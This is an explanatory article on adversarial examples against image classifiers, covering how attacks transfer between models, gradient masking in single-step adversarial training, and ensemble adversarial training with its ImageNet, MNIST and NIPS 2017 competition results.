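# Ensemble and smoothness-based adversarial training against transferred attacks

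## Why attacks on one model work on another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label. If an attacker adds faint computed noise to a photograph of a panda, a person still sees a panda, but the classifier may return "gibbon". The same noise also tends to work on other classifiers. An attacker who cannot see inside a company's model can therefore download a different model, compute the noise there, and send the company the altered picture, which its model will often get wrong too. Ensemble adversarial training and smoothness-based adversarial training are families of training methods meant to prevent this.

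A transferred attack is an adversarial example computed on one model, the source model (many papers say "surrogate"), and given to a different model, the target, which the attacker wants to fool. Other attacks need more access to the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes directly with the target's parameters, the numbers set by training. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many inputs and learns from its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides query attacks into score-based ones, which use the target's numerical scores, and decision-based ones, which use only its label. In a transferred attack, the first input the target receives can be the finished adversarial example, so limiting the number of queries does not protect the target.

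### How an attack finds its perturbation

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The perturbation budget ε is the most that an attacker may add to or subtract from any one of these numbers. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget for experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 16/255, or about 6% of the range.

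A classifier's loss L is a number that is high when the model gives the right label little probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the routine used to train the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

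Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and ∇ₓL the input gradient. Each pixel value moves by ε, up where the gradient's entry is positive and down where it is negative. For the panda, an ε of 0.007 was enough, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

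Such small changes have a large effect mostly because there are so many pixels. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n even when ε, the limit on each pixel's change, stays fixed.

One step is crude, though, because the gradient changes as the picture moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

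xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript is the step number, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

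They also gave adversarial training, the practice of training a model on attacks against itself, the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find, for each picture, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is to choose the weights that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible, where E is the average over pictures and their labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD. Each training step attacks the current weights, then updates them on the attacked pictures.

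On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way kept 46% accuracy against a multi-step white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred attacks. These figures are robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a stated attack and budget, as opposed to clean accuracy on unmodified pictures. The gap is one reason to treat transferred attacks separately, because they are the weaker threat and a defender may be able to stop them even when white-box security is unachievable.

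### The first signs of transfer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced adversarial examples in deep networks and also reported that they transfer between models. Examples made for one small MNIST network caused 20.3% error in another with smaller layers, while random noise of larger average size caused none. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, at 6.6% error. A fair share of the examples also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of digit images.

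*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that attacks transfer between quite different kinds of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees. It also reported attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples after only 800 queries. The attackers used these queries to train their source model to copy the target's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same method against a network hosted by MetaMind, where 84.24% of the examples succeeded. The method combines a query attack with a transferred one, which matters when comparing its success rates with those of purely transferred attacks. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that an attacker who trains a source model on separate data relies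 somewhat on luck, while one who copies the target can raise the success rate with more effort.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, then moved from toy datasets to ImageNet. Pictures computed to fool a single model easily caused errors in a second model, but made it give a particular wrong label at most 4% of the time. They also sent pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, knowing nothing about its model or training data. Of 100 pictures computed on one network, 57 received labels unrelated to their content, compared with 76 of 100 computed on four networks at once. These counts are approximate because they judged the labels by eye.

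### What happens to the target's loss

A short calculation accounts for much of this. For a small perturbation, the target's loss changes almost in a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the target's input gradient at x, and g·δ is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). The source model has no place in this formula except through δ. An attacker picks δ to suit the source's gradient, and the attack transfers to the extent that the same δ has a positive dot product with the target's.

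Suppose an image has three pixel values, each of which an attacker can change by at most ε = 0.1, and the target model's loss gradient is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2). A white-box attacker follows the signs of this gradient and uses δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06. Another attacker has only a source model, whose gradient is (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). All its signs are positive, so this attacker uses δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the target's loss by 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04. The transferred attack achieves two thirds of the white-box increase because the gradients differ in sign only at the second pixel, to which the target is least sensitive. If they differed in sign only at the first pixel, the increase would be −0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.

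Under this linear approximation, no δ in the budget gains more than the white-box step's 0.06. If a transferred attack does better than a white-box one on a real model, the approximation is inaccurate near that image. One common cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are misleading, so attacks that follow them can miss adversarial examples nearby.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the general form of the expansion in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. The size of the target's gradient determines how much any attack can gain, and the alignment of the two models' gradients determines how much of that gain a transferred attack keeps. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ instead of its largest entry, the fraction kept is exactly the cosine of the angle between the gradients (about 0.79 for the two above). They also consider how much the source model's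 loss changes when the attacker retrains that model on a fresh sample of data, which the formula leaves out. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may have found a quirk of one training run. In their tests on telling handwritten 8s from 9s, the more strongly regularised version of each kind of model (the one held to a simpler function during training) had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better.

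These were small models, and the account fits large ones less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal to one another, with cosines close to zero. The formula implies that hardly any attacks should transfer between such networks. But when Liu and colleagues moved images along the gradient of VGG-16, ResNet-50 labelled only 15% of them correctly.

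Part of the answer may be that a value close to zero can still matter when a picture has 150,528 numbers. Suppose all the entries of the target's gradient are equally large, and the source gets the sign right for 52% of them. The transferred step then keeps 4% of the white-box gain, whereas random signs would typically keep between about -0.25% and 0.25%. That 4% can be enough to change a label, because the white-box gain summed over all the pixel values can be many times what is needed.

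The perturbations were also large, averaging around 9% of the pixel range, and a gradient measured at the original image is unreliable at that distance. The decision boundaries, the surfaces at which a model's label changes, did line up, at least in the plane that Liu and colleagues plotted around an example image. Compatible with this, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of their regions. Two models can therefore differ in their single steepest direction and still share many harmful directions. The first-order account is best treated as accurate for small perturbation budgets and approximate for large ones.

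The difference between one step and many shows up in attack results too. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tried the results on VGG-16:

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| EMI-FGSM, ten steps with averaged gradients | 100.0% | 84.7% |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD started from the original image. Its extra steps make it far stronger against the source model, ResNet-50, but weaker against VGG-16, presumably because the later steps follow local curvature in ResNet-50's loss that VGG-16 does not share. EMI-FGSM uses momentum across steps and averages the gradient over several nearby points, which should reduce the effect of some of that curvature. Transferred I-FGSM is therefore a fairly easy test for a defence.

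### Where a defender can intervene

The most direct defense is to compute adversarial examples on other models and add them to the target's training data. This trains the target to have low loss at x + δ for the kinds of perturbation δ that an outside attacker would send. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, using several pre-trained models that were kept fixed.

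Another option is to make the loss gradient change less from point to point. When a model classifies a picture correctly and confidently, its loss is near zero and its gradient is usually small, so much of the loss an attack adds comes from the gradient growing as the attack changes the picture. If the gradient starts small and stays nearly constant across the whole perturbation budget (the smoothness β bounds how fast it changes), no perturbation δ within that budget raises the loss much, whichever model it came from.

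A defender who can run several models can also train them so that their gradients point in different directions. A δ that raises one model's loss then has little effect on the others' loss, or even lowers it. But different gradients may not be enough to prevent transfer. Liu and colleagues measured near-orthogonal gradients among five networks that had not been trained to differ, and attacks still transferred between them.

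The word "ensemble" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. In ensemble adversarial training, the ensemble is the set of source models used to generate attacks during training. The defender deploys only the trained model and can delete the source models. A model ensemble is several models deployed together with their outputs combined, so every model has to run on every input. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple model ensemble of twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. It misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples designed to fool all twelve networks together, and still misclassified 87.9% of those designed to fool just one.

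## How single-step adversarial training hides a model's weakness

Training on multi-step attacks is slow because every step needs a new gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried it on ImageNet, but it took a lot of compute and brought no benefit, so they trained on a single-step attack instead. They used Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time. In each batch of 32 pictures, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples computed on the model's current weights. They chose the maximum pixel change for each adversarial example at random, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

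The attack was a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, which moves the picture towards y_LL, the label that the model considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Kurakin and colleagues preferred Step-LL to FGSM because it avoided a problem they called label leaking. A model trained on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of them correctly at the largest perturbation budget, but only 76.6% of clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and they believed the model had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without the true labels, and suggests that it happens because a step along the gradient can lower the loss after single-step training.

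At ε = 16, the Step-LL model classified 73.9% of Step-LL examples correctly, compared with 29.5% for the same network after ordinary training, and lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Its accuracy against the multi-step version of the attack was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. But multi-step examples seemed to transfer badly. Between two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, 56% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with only 13% of the multi-step least-likely ones. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their model had "indirect robustness" against outside attackers, since it resisted single-step attacks and multi-step ones rarely transferred.

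This argument had a gap. The transfer experiment used only undefended networks, so it could not show how single-step examples from another network would affect the defended one.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr and colleagues, in the paper that introduced ensemble adversarial training, explained why the gap mattered. Training on FGSM replaces the hard inner problem of adversarial training with a single step, so that the objective becomes:

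min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

Here x_FGSM is the picture after the FGSM step. The weights θ matter twice, once in the loss and once in the gradient that FGSM follows. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model resist perturbations, or by bending the loss around each picture so that FGSM picks a poor perturbation. A sufficiently flexible model has at least two very different solutions θ*. In the robust one, no perturbation in the budget does much harm:

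L(θ*, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the other, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, harmful perturbations exist but FGSM misses them (≪ means "is much smaller than"):

L(θ*, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y)

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, which an attack can change by at most 0.06. The loss is 0.05 at the original value and rises very slightly at first as the pixel gets brighter, so FGSM brightens it by the full 0.06. There the loss is only 0.02, whereas darkening the pixel by 0.06 would have raised it to 3. Training uses only the loss at the brightened value, so it doesn't adjust the weights to reduce the high loss at the darker one.

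This is a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues also compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers intended.

It differs from ordinary overfitting because training made the attack itself worse. If the model had only memorised how to handle one kind of perturbation, the perturbations computed on it should still fool other networks as often as before. But Step-LL examples from an ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error in Inception v4, a newer network in the same family, while those from the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 31.1%.

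### The evidence on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin's model on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/256. These are the error rates for it and for an ordinary Inception v3:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures, full test set) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
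| Random step, then Step-LL, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two-step version of Step-LL, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box Step-LL result understates the trained model's weakness. That attack raised the error only 4.6 points above the clean rate. Examples from Inception v4 raised it 14.3 points, about three times as much, even though they were computed without access to the target's weights. Training cut the error on these transferred examples by 7.5 points, compared with 43 points for the white-box attack. Masking the target's gradient doesn't stop an outside attacker, because the attack doesn't use that gradient.

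The attack in the fourth row is a small change to FGSM that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get around the bent region close to the picture. It first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and spends the rest of the budget following it:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y))

Here N(0, I) is random noise, drawn independently for each pixel value. The method is called R+FGSM, and the ImageNet figures come from its Step-LL counterpart with α = ε/2. In the one-pixel example, the random step darkens the pixel by 0.03 half of the time. If the loss at that point increases as the pixel gets darker, the gradient step then darkens it the rest of the way and reaches the loss of 3.

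R+FGSM raised the error of Kurakin's model from 26.6% to 64.8% while computing only one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the model's own gradient. This is surprising because R+FGSM ought to be weaker than FGSM. With α = ε/2, any pixel value for which the random sign and the gradient sign disagree ends up where it started, which leaves much of the allowed perturbation unused.

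That last result did not hold for a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, which Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way. There, the two-step attack caused more errors (41.6%) than the random-step one (37.5%). As before, though, the network made more errors on Step-LL examples transferred from another model, Inception v4 (31.0%), than on white-box ones (21.4%).

The random step helps only white-box attackers. It made transferred attacks weaker. Examples from Inception v4 caused 31.4% error in Kurakin's model with the random step and 36.3% without it.

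### Why this was masking and not a flat loss

A single-step attack can also fail because the loss is nearly flat across the whole perturbation budget, so no attack can raise it much. Tramèr and colleagues made three measurements that distinguish this robustness from a hidden weakness.

They first measured the approximation ratio, which is the loss that the single-step attack reaches divided by the highest loss a multi-step attack can find. Over 1,000 test pictures, it averaged 19% for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for Kurakin's model. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training. Even on an ordinary network, a single step reaches only about a fifth of the available loss, though that is often enough to change the label. The multi-step attack may not have found the true maximum, so the real ratios could be lower.

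They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for Kurakin's. If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the same amount, these similarities would mean that they changed 56.5% and 51% of the values in the same direction. After training, the direction of the single step was almost random relative to that of the successful multi-step attack.

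The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out a flat loss. The previous two numbers don't quite rule it out, since the gradient of a very flat function can also point anywhere. A step along a larger gradient should normally raise the loss more, but here it raised it less. So the loss was steep near the pictures, and the steepness was misleading. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures, they saw sharp curvature very close to the original that had little to do with the shape of the loss further out.

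Masking can also occur with small gradients, so a rise in gradient size is not a general test for it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training pictures, blocked FGSM on MNIST when the attacker computed the attack on the defended model, but FGSM examples from an undistilled source model still fooled the defended model.

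Adversarial training that produces real robustness tends to make the loss smoother and closer to linear, unlike single-step training that hides a model's weakness. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that this effect was strong enough for simple attacks to do about as well as complex ones.

One of the four network designs in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments used input dropout, which randomly blanks out part of each picture during training. After training on FGSM, this network had 11.6% error on white-box FGSM examples and 11.1% on R+FGSM examples, so it showed no sign of masking. When they removed the input dropout and trained the network again, its FGSM error fell to 4.3%, but its R+FGSM error rose to 40.6%. Anyone testing only with FGSM would have chosen the second network, which was nearly four times worse against the randomised attack. They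 suspect that the random blanking varied the perturbations enough to keep training away from the degenerate minimum. Input dropout reduces accuracy substantially on ImageNet, so they instead computed some of the training attacks on other models.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not make the MNIST models robust to PGD either. A network trained on R+FGSM correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD.

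### The same failure in later work

In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step adversarial training had since scaled to ImageNet and superseded their results. They also mentioned a "surprising" 2020 finding by Wong and colleagues that training on R+FGSM, with a well-chosen step size and early stopping, can give white-box robustness comparable to multi-step training.

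The early stopping matters because the failure tends to begin partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does early in training, and that the sharp curvature appears later. Researchers now call the collapse catastrophic overfitting. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the collapse is preceded by a few "abnormal" training examples whose loss goes down even though the attack was supposed to raise it.

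Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and recorded the event in much finer detail by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval, and someone watching the usual training statistics would have thought the run was going well.

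Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69–77%. This is strong, direct evidence for the two-minima account, since the training loss is nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights. However, it comes from a small network and dataset, and nobody has a similar record for Kurakin's model, so we don't know whether that model was ever robust before collapsing. Later repairs, including penalties that keep gradients aligned around each image, try to prevent the collapse without the extra computation of multi-step attacks.

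A slightly stronger attack does not always reveal the weakness. In Pan's run, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% while accuracy against the ten-step version collapsed.

### Warning signs in an evaluation

A white-box attacker can also compute an attack on another network and transfer it to the target, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best transferred one. If a defence scores better against white-box attacks than against transferred ones, a stronger white-box attack must exist, and the white-box score overstates the model's robustness. Kurakin's model showed this pattern, with 26.6% error under the white-box attack and 36.3% under the transferred one. Adding the random step reversed it, raising the white-box error to 64.8%, while no transferred version of the new attack caused more than 34.0% error.

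*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators never to test only with the attack used in training, and to try transferred attacks from an undefended model as similar to the target as possible. It also recommends comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can be stronger on average and still fail on images where a transferred attack succeeds.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list four other signs of masking:

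- single-step attacks beat multi-step ones
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some pictures
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful

Athalye and colleagues separate gradient masking that a model learns, as Kurakin's did, from masking that a defence causes by design, such as by adding randomness or a step with no gradient. Of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference, seven relied on the designed kind, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still calls masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails.

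Kurakin's model shows that these signs are unreliable. Multi-step attacks were much more effective against it than single-step ones, so that check would have raised no suspicion of masking. Its accuracy on Step-LL examples did not fall as the budget grew (73.5% at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16), which suggests masking, but the ordinary network's accuracy barely changed either (30.8% and 29.5%). Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the signs, yet still depended mostly on obfuscated gradients. An attack that averaged the gradient over the noise defeated it.

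## Training on attacks from several static models

Single-step adversarial training generates its attacks from the model being trained, so training can weaken the attacks instead of improving the model. Ensemble adversarial training takes most of its attacks from static models, which are trained beforehand and do not change. Tramèr and colleagues designed it to defend against attackers who cannot see the target model's weights. It worked well against the transferred attacks of 2017, but much less well against those published over the next three years.

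### The algorithm

The defender first chooses the static models. For each ImageNet network they trained, Tramèr and colleagues used two or three, with different architectures. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Choose one source at random, which is either a static model or the model in training.
3. Compute Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the pictures, and put the attacked versions in their place.
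4. Update the weights of the model in training to lower its loss on the mixed batch. The static models keep their weights.

Each batch held 16 pictures, 8 of which were adversarial examples. The model in training supplies about a third of the attacks when there are two static models and a quarter when there are three.

For the attacked half of the batch, the objective is:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δₛ, y) ]

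Here s is the randomly chosen source and δₛ is the perturbation computed on it. If the source is the model in training, δₛ depends on θ, as in single-step adversarial training. If the source is static, δₛ doesn't depend on θ, so training can lower the loss only by making the model classify x + δₛ correctly.

In the one-pixel example from the previous section, FGSM always brightened the pixel, so it missed the loss of 3 on the darker side. An attack on a static model whose loss rises as the pixel gets darker would produce the darkened picture. The model being trained would then have a loss of 3 on that picture, and changing its gradient at the original picture would not remove this example from training. A defender can compute the static perturbations once, before training starts, and reuse them throughout.

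A variant called gray-box adversarial training computes attacks on earlier checkpoints of the model being trained, so the defender needs no separate networks. Saved checkpoints are also static, so later updates to the model cannot weaken attacks computed on them. But the checkpoints share their architecture and training history with the current model, so their perturbations are probably less varied than those from unrelated networks.

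Training on attacks from static models does not prevent ordinary overfitting. A model could learn to handle the perturbations that two or three networks produce but fail on those from a fourth.

### What the theorem requires of future attacks

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on some sources of data and tested on another. They treated each static model's adversarial examples as one source of training data and a future attacker's examples as the test data. The theorem bounds a model's error on a future attack if the model resists the static models' attacks and the future attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those attacks.

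The formal version leaves out the clean pictures and the attacks on the model in training, for simplicity. Let A₁, …, Aₖ be the distributions of adversarial examples from the k static models, and A* the distribution from the future attacker. The training set has N examples, N/k from each static model. Let R̂(h) be the average loss of a model h on this training set, and R*(h) its expected loss on A*. If the models in the class H are bounded functions, then with probability at least 1 − p, every h in H satisfies:

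|R̂(h) − R*(h)| ≤ disc + 2·R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

The last term shrinks as the training set grows. So does R_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in H can fit random noise. The first term, the discrepancy, does not shrink with more data:

disc = (1/k) Σᵢ sup over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[h₁(x) = h₂(x)] − P_A*[h₁(x) = h₂(x)] |

For each static model, this measures the largest change in how often two networks h₁ and h₂ agree between the training attack and the future attack. Suppose two networks give the same label to 90% of the pictures attacked through a static model, but to only 40% of the future attacker's pictures. That static model contributes at least 0.5. If the others contribute as much, a network with 10% error on the training attacks could have 60% error or more on the future attack without contradicting the theorem.

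Tramèr and colleagues describe the condition as one about how networks rank under each attack. If the static attacks cause many more errors in one network than in another, the future attack should too. This requirement is broader than the phrase "much stronger" suggests, because the discrepancy measures any difference between the attacks. The inequality holds even if the future attack exceeds the perturbation budget, although the discrepancy may then be large.

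The attacker chooses A* after the defender has finished training, and the theorem does not guarantee that the discrepancy will be small. Nobody can compute the discrepancy for large networks, because it involves every pair of networks in H. The complexity term is also large for networks flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels. The theorem therefore gives no usable bound for an ImageNet classifier. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that stronger formal guarantees seemed unattainable at that scale, and relied on experiments.

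### Results on ImageNet

They trained three networks this way. The first was an Inception v3, with another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2 (ResNets are a family of very deep image classifiers) as static models. The second was also an Inception v3, with Inception ResNet v2 added as a third static model. The third was an Inception ResNet v2, with Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 as static models.

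The test assumed an attacker who knows the training method and the architectures of all the networks involved, but not the target's weights. Tramèr and colleagues computed the attacks on three holdout networks that had played no part in the training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They also attacked all three together. With five methods (FGSM, Step-LL, Step-LL with a random first step, I-FGSM and PGD), this made 20 attacks. The last column below gives the top-1 error, the share of pictures whose first-choice label is wrong, under the most successful of the 20:

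| Model and training | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two static models | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three static models | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 21.4% | 34.5% |
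| Inception ResNet v2, two static models | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The attacks had a budget of 16/256 and were tested on 10,000 random test pictures. For Inception ResNet v2, the error under the worst transferred attack was only 7.4 points higher than the ordinary network's error on clean pictures. The method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 2.2 points. Changing the holdout networks or using a smaller budget made little difference, and attacks computed on one of the defended Inception v3 networks did not work well on the other.

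The strongest of the 20 attacks were the FGSM ones, which are single-step and closely related to the Step-LL attack the models had trained on. Multi-step attacks transferred poorly, and attacking all three holdout networks at once was no better than attacking them one at a time. The discrepancy in the theorem was therefore likely to be small even for the hardest attacks tested.

The models remained weak against white-box attacks. Their error under multi-step attacks and under Step-LL with a random first step was similar to that of Kurakin's model. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this weakness matters less against an outside attacker, so long as such attacks do not transfer. But they noted that if the target returns its confidence in each label, an outside attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the scores. The attacker can then run the random-step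 attack almost as if the model were open.

### Decoupling and diversity

Using static models decouples the attack from the weights being trained and makes the perturbations more diverse. Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the benefit to decoupling. Moving from single-step adversarial training to two static models cut Inception v3's highest error rate on transferred attacks by 6.8 points, and adding a third static model cut it by another 0.6. With 10,000 test images, each of these error rates has a standard error of about half a point, so the second gain could be chance.

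The third static model also raised the white-box Step-LL error from 30.0% to 43.3%. They attribute this to the smaller share of white-box attacks in training, which fell from a third to a quarter, and count it as lost robustness. But part of the rise may be better explained by the white-box attack becoming more accurate, which should produce more errors even if the network is no weaker. Step-LL's approximation ratio was 7% on Kurakin's model, 13% on the network trained with two static models, and 18% on the one trained with three, nearly as high as on an ordinary network.

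The network trained with two static models still shows a sign of masking, since a transferred attack caused a higher error rate (34.0%) than white-box Step-LL (30.0%). Inception ResNet v2 shows the same sign, with a gap of one point. With three static models, the white-box attack causes more error than the transferred one, as is normal. More static models may therefore have reduced the masking further, although the transferred error hardly shows it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that training on several models' attacks largely overcomes masking, which is a slightly stronger claim than this evidence supports.

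Tramèr and colleagues also counted the harmful directions around each picture. They searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations, each within the budget and able to change the label. If k such perturbations match the gradient's signs equally well, each has at most 1/√k of the agreement that a white-box step has. At k = 100 that is a tenth, so a picture with 100 such perturbations is very easy to attack. An ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 harmful directions for about 30% of the pictures. At the larger budgets, Kurakin's model had none for about 80% of the pictures and 90 or more for most of the rest. The search follows the model's own gradient, so a masked gradient can explain why it found none for that 80%. After training with two static models, the model had many harmful directions for only a small fraction of pictures.

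The MNIST experiments mostly support decoupling. Tramèr and colleagues trained four small network designs, A to D, with no static model, with one static model of the same design, or with three of different designs. These are the highest error rates over 12 transferred attacks:

| Network | No static model | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B (with input dropout) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
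| C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

For A and C, most of the gain came with the first static model, which added little diversity because it had the same design. B showed no masking to begin with and gained little. D was close to linear, which also made it less prone to masking, and training on attacks from one static copy of itself made it worse. Using three static models cut its average error over the 12 attacks from 23.5% to 15.6%, so diversity seems to have mattered more for D.

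### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defence may miss an attack that others would find. Google Brain therefore organised a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences. Kurakin and colleagues report that every attack ran on the same pictures and every defence then classified the results. The organisers collected new pictures so that nobody could have trained on them, and kept the 5,000 used in the final evaluation secret. Attackers could not query the defences. The maximum change to each pixel value ranged from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

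The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was entered as a baseline. It ranked first among 70 submissions in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the attacks, compared with 89.9% for the next defence. The pictures were deliberately easy, and the model classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, which gave attackers direct access to it, and most of the final defences built on it. The winner of the final round, among 107 teams, also scored 95.3%. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning defence averaged the outputs of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained. A denoiser in front of each network had learned to remove perturbations from 14 kinds of attack, most of them multi-step attacks on many models at once. The second-placed defence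 randomly resized and padded each picture before giving it to the released model, and scored 92.4%.

These averages include many weak attacks. The winning defence's accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. A team that randomly perturbed each picture before passing it to the released model had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

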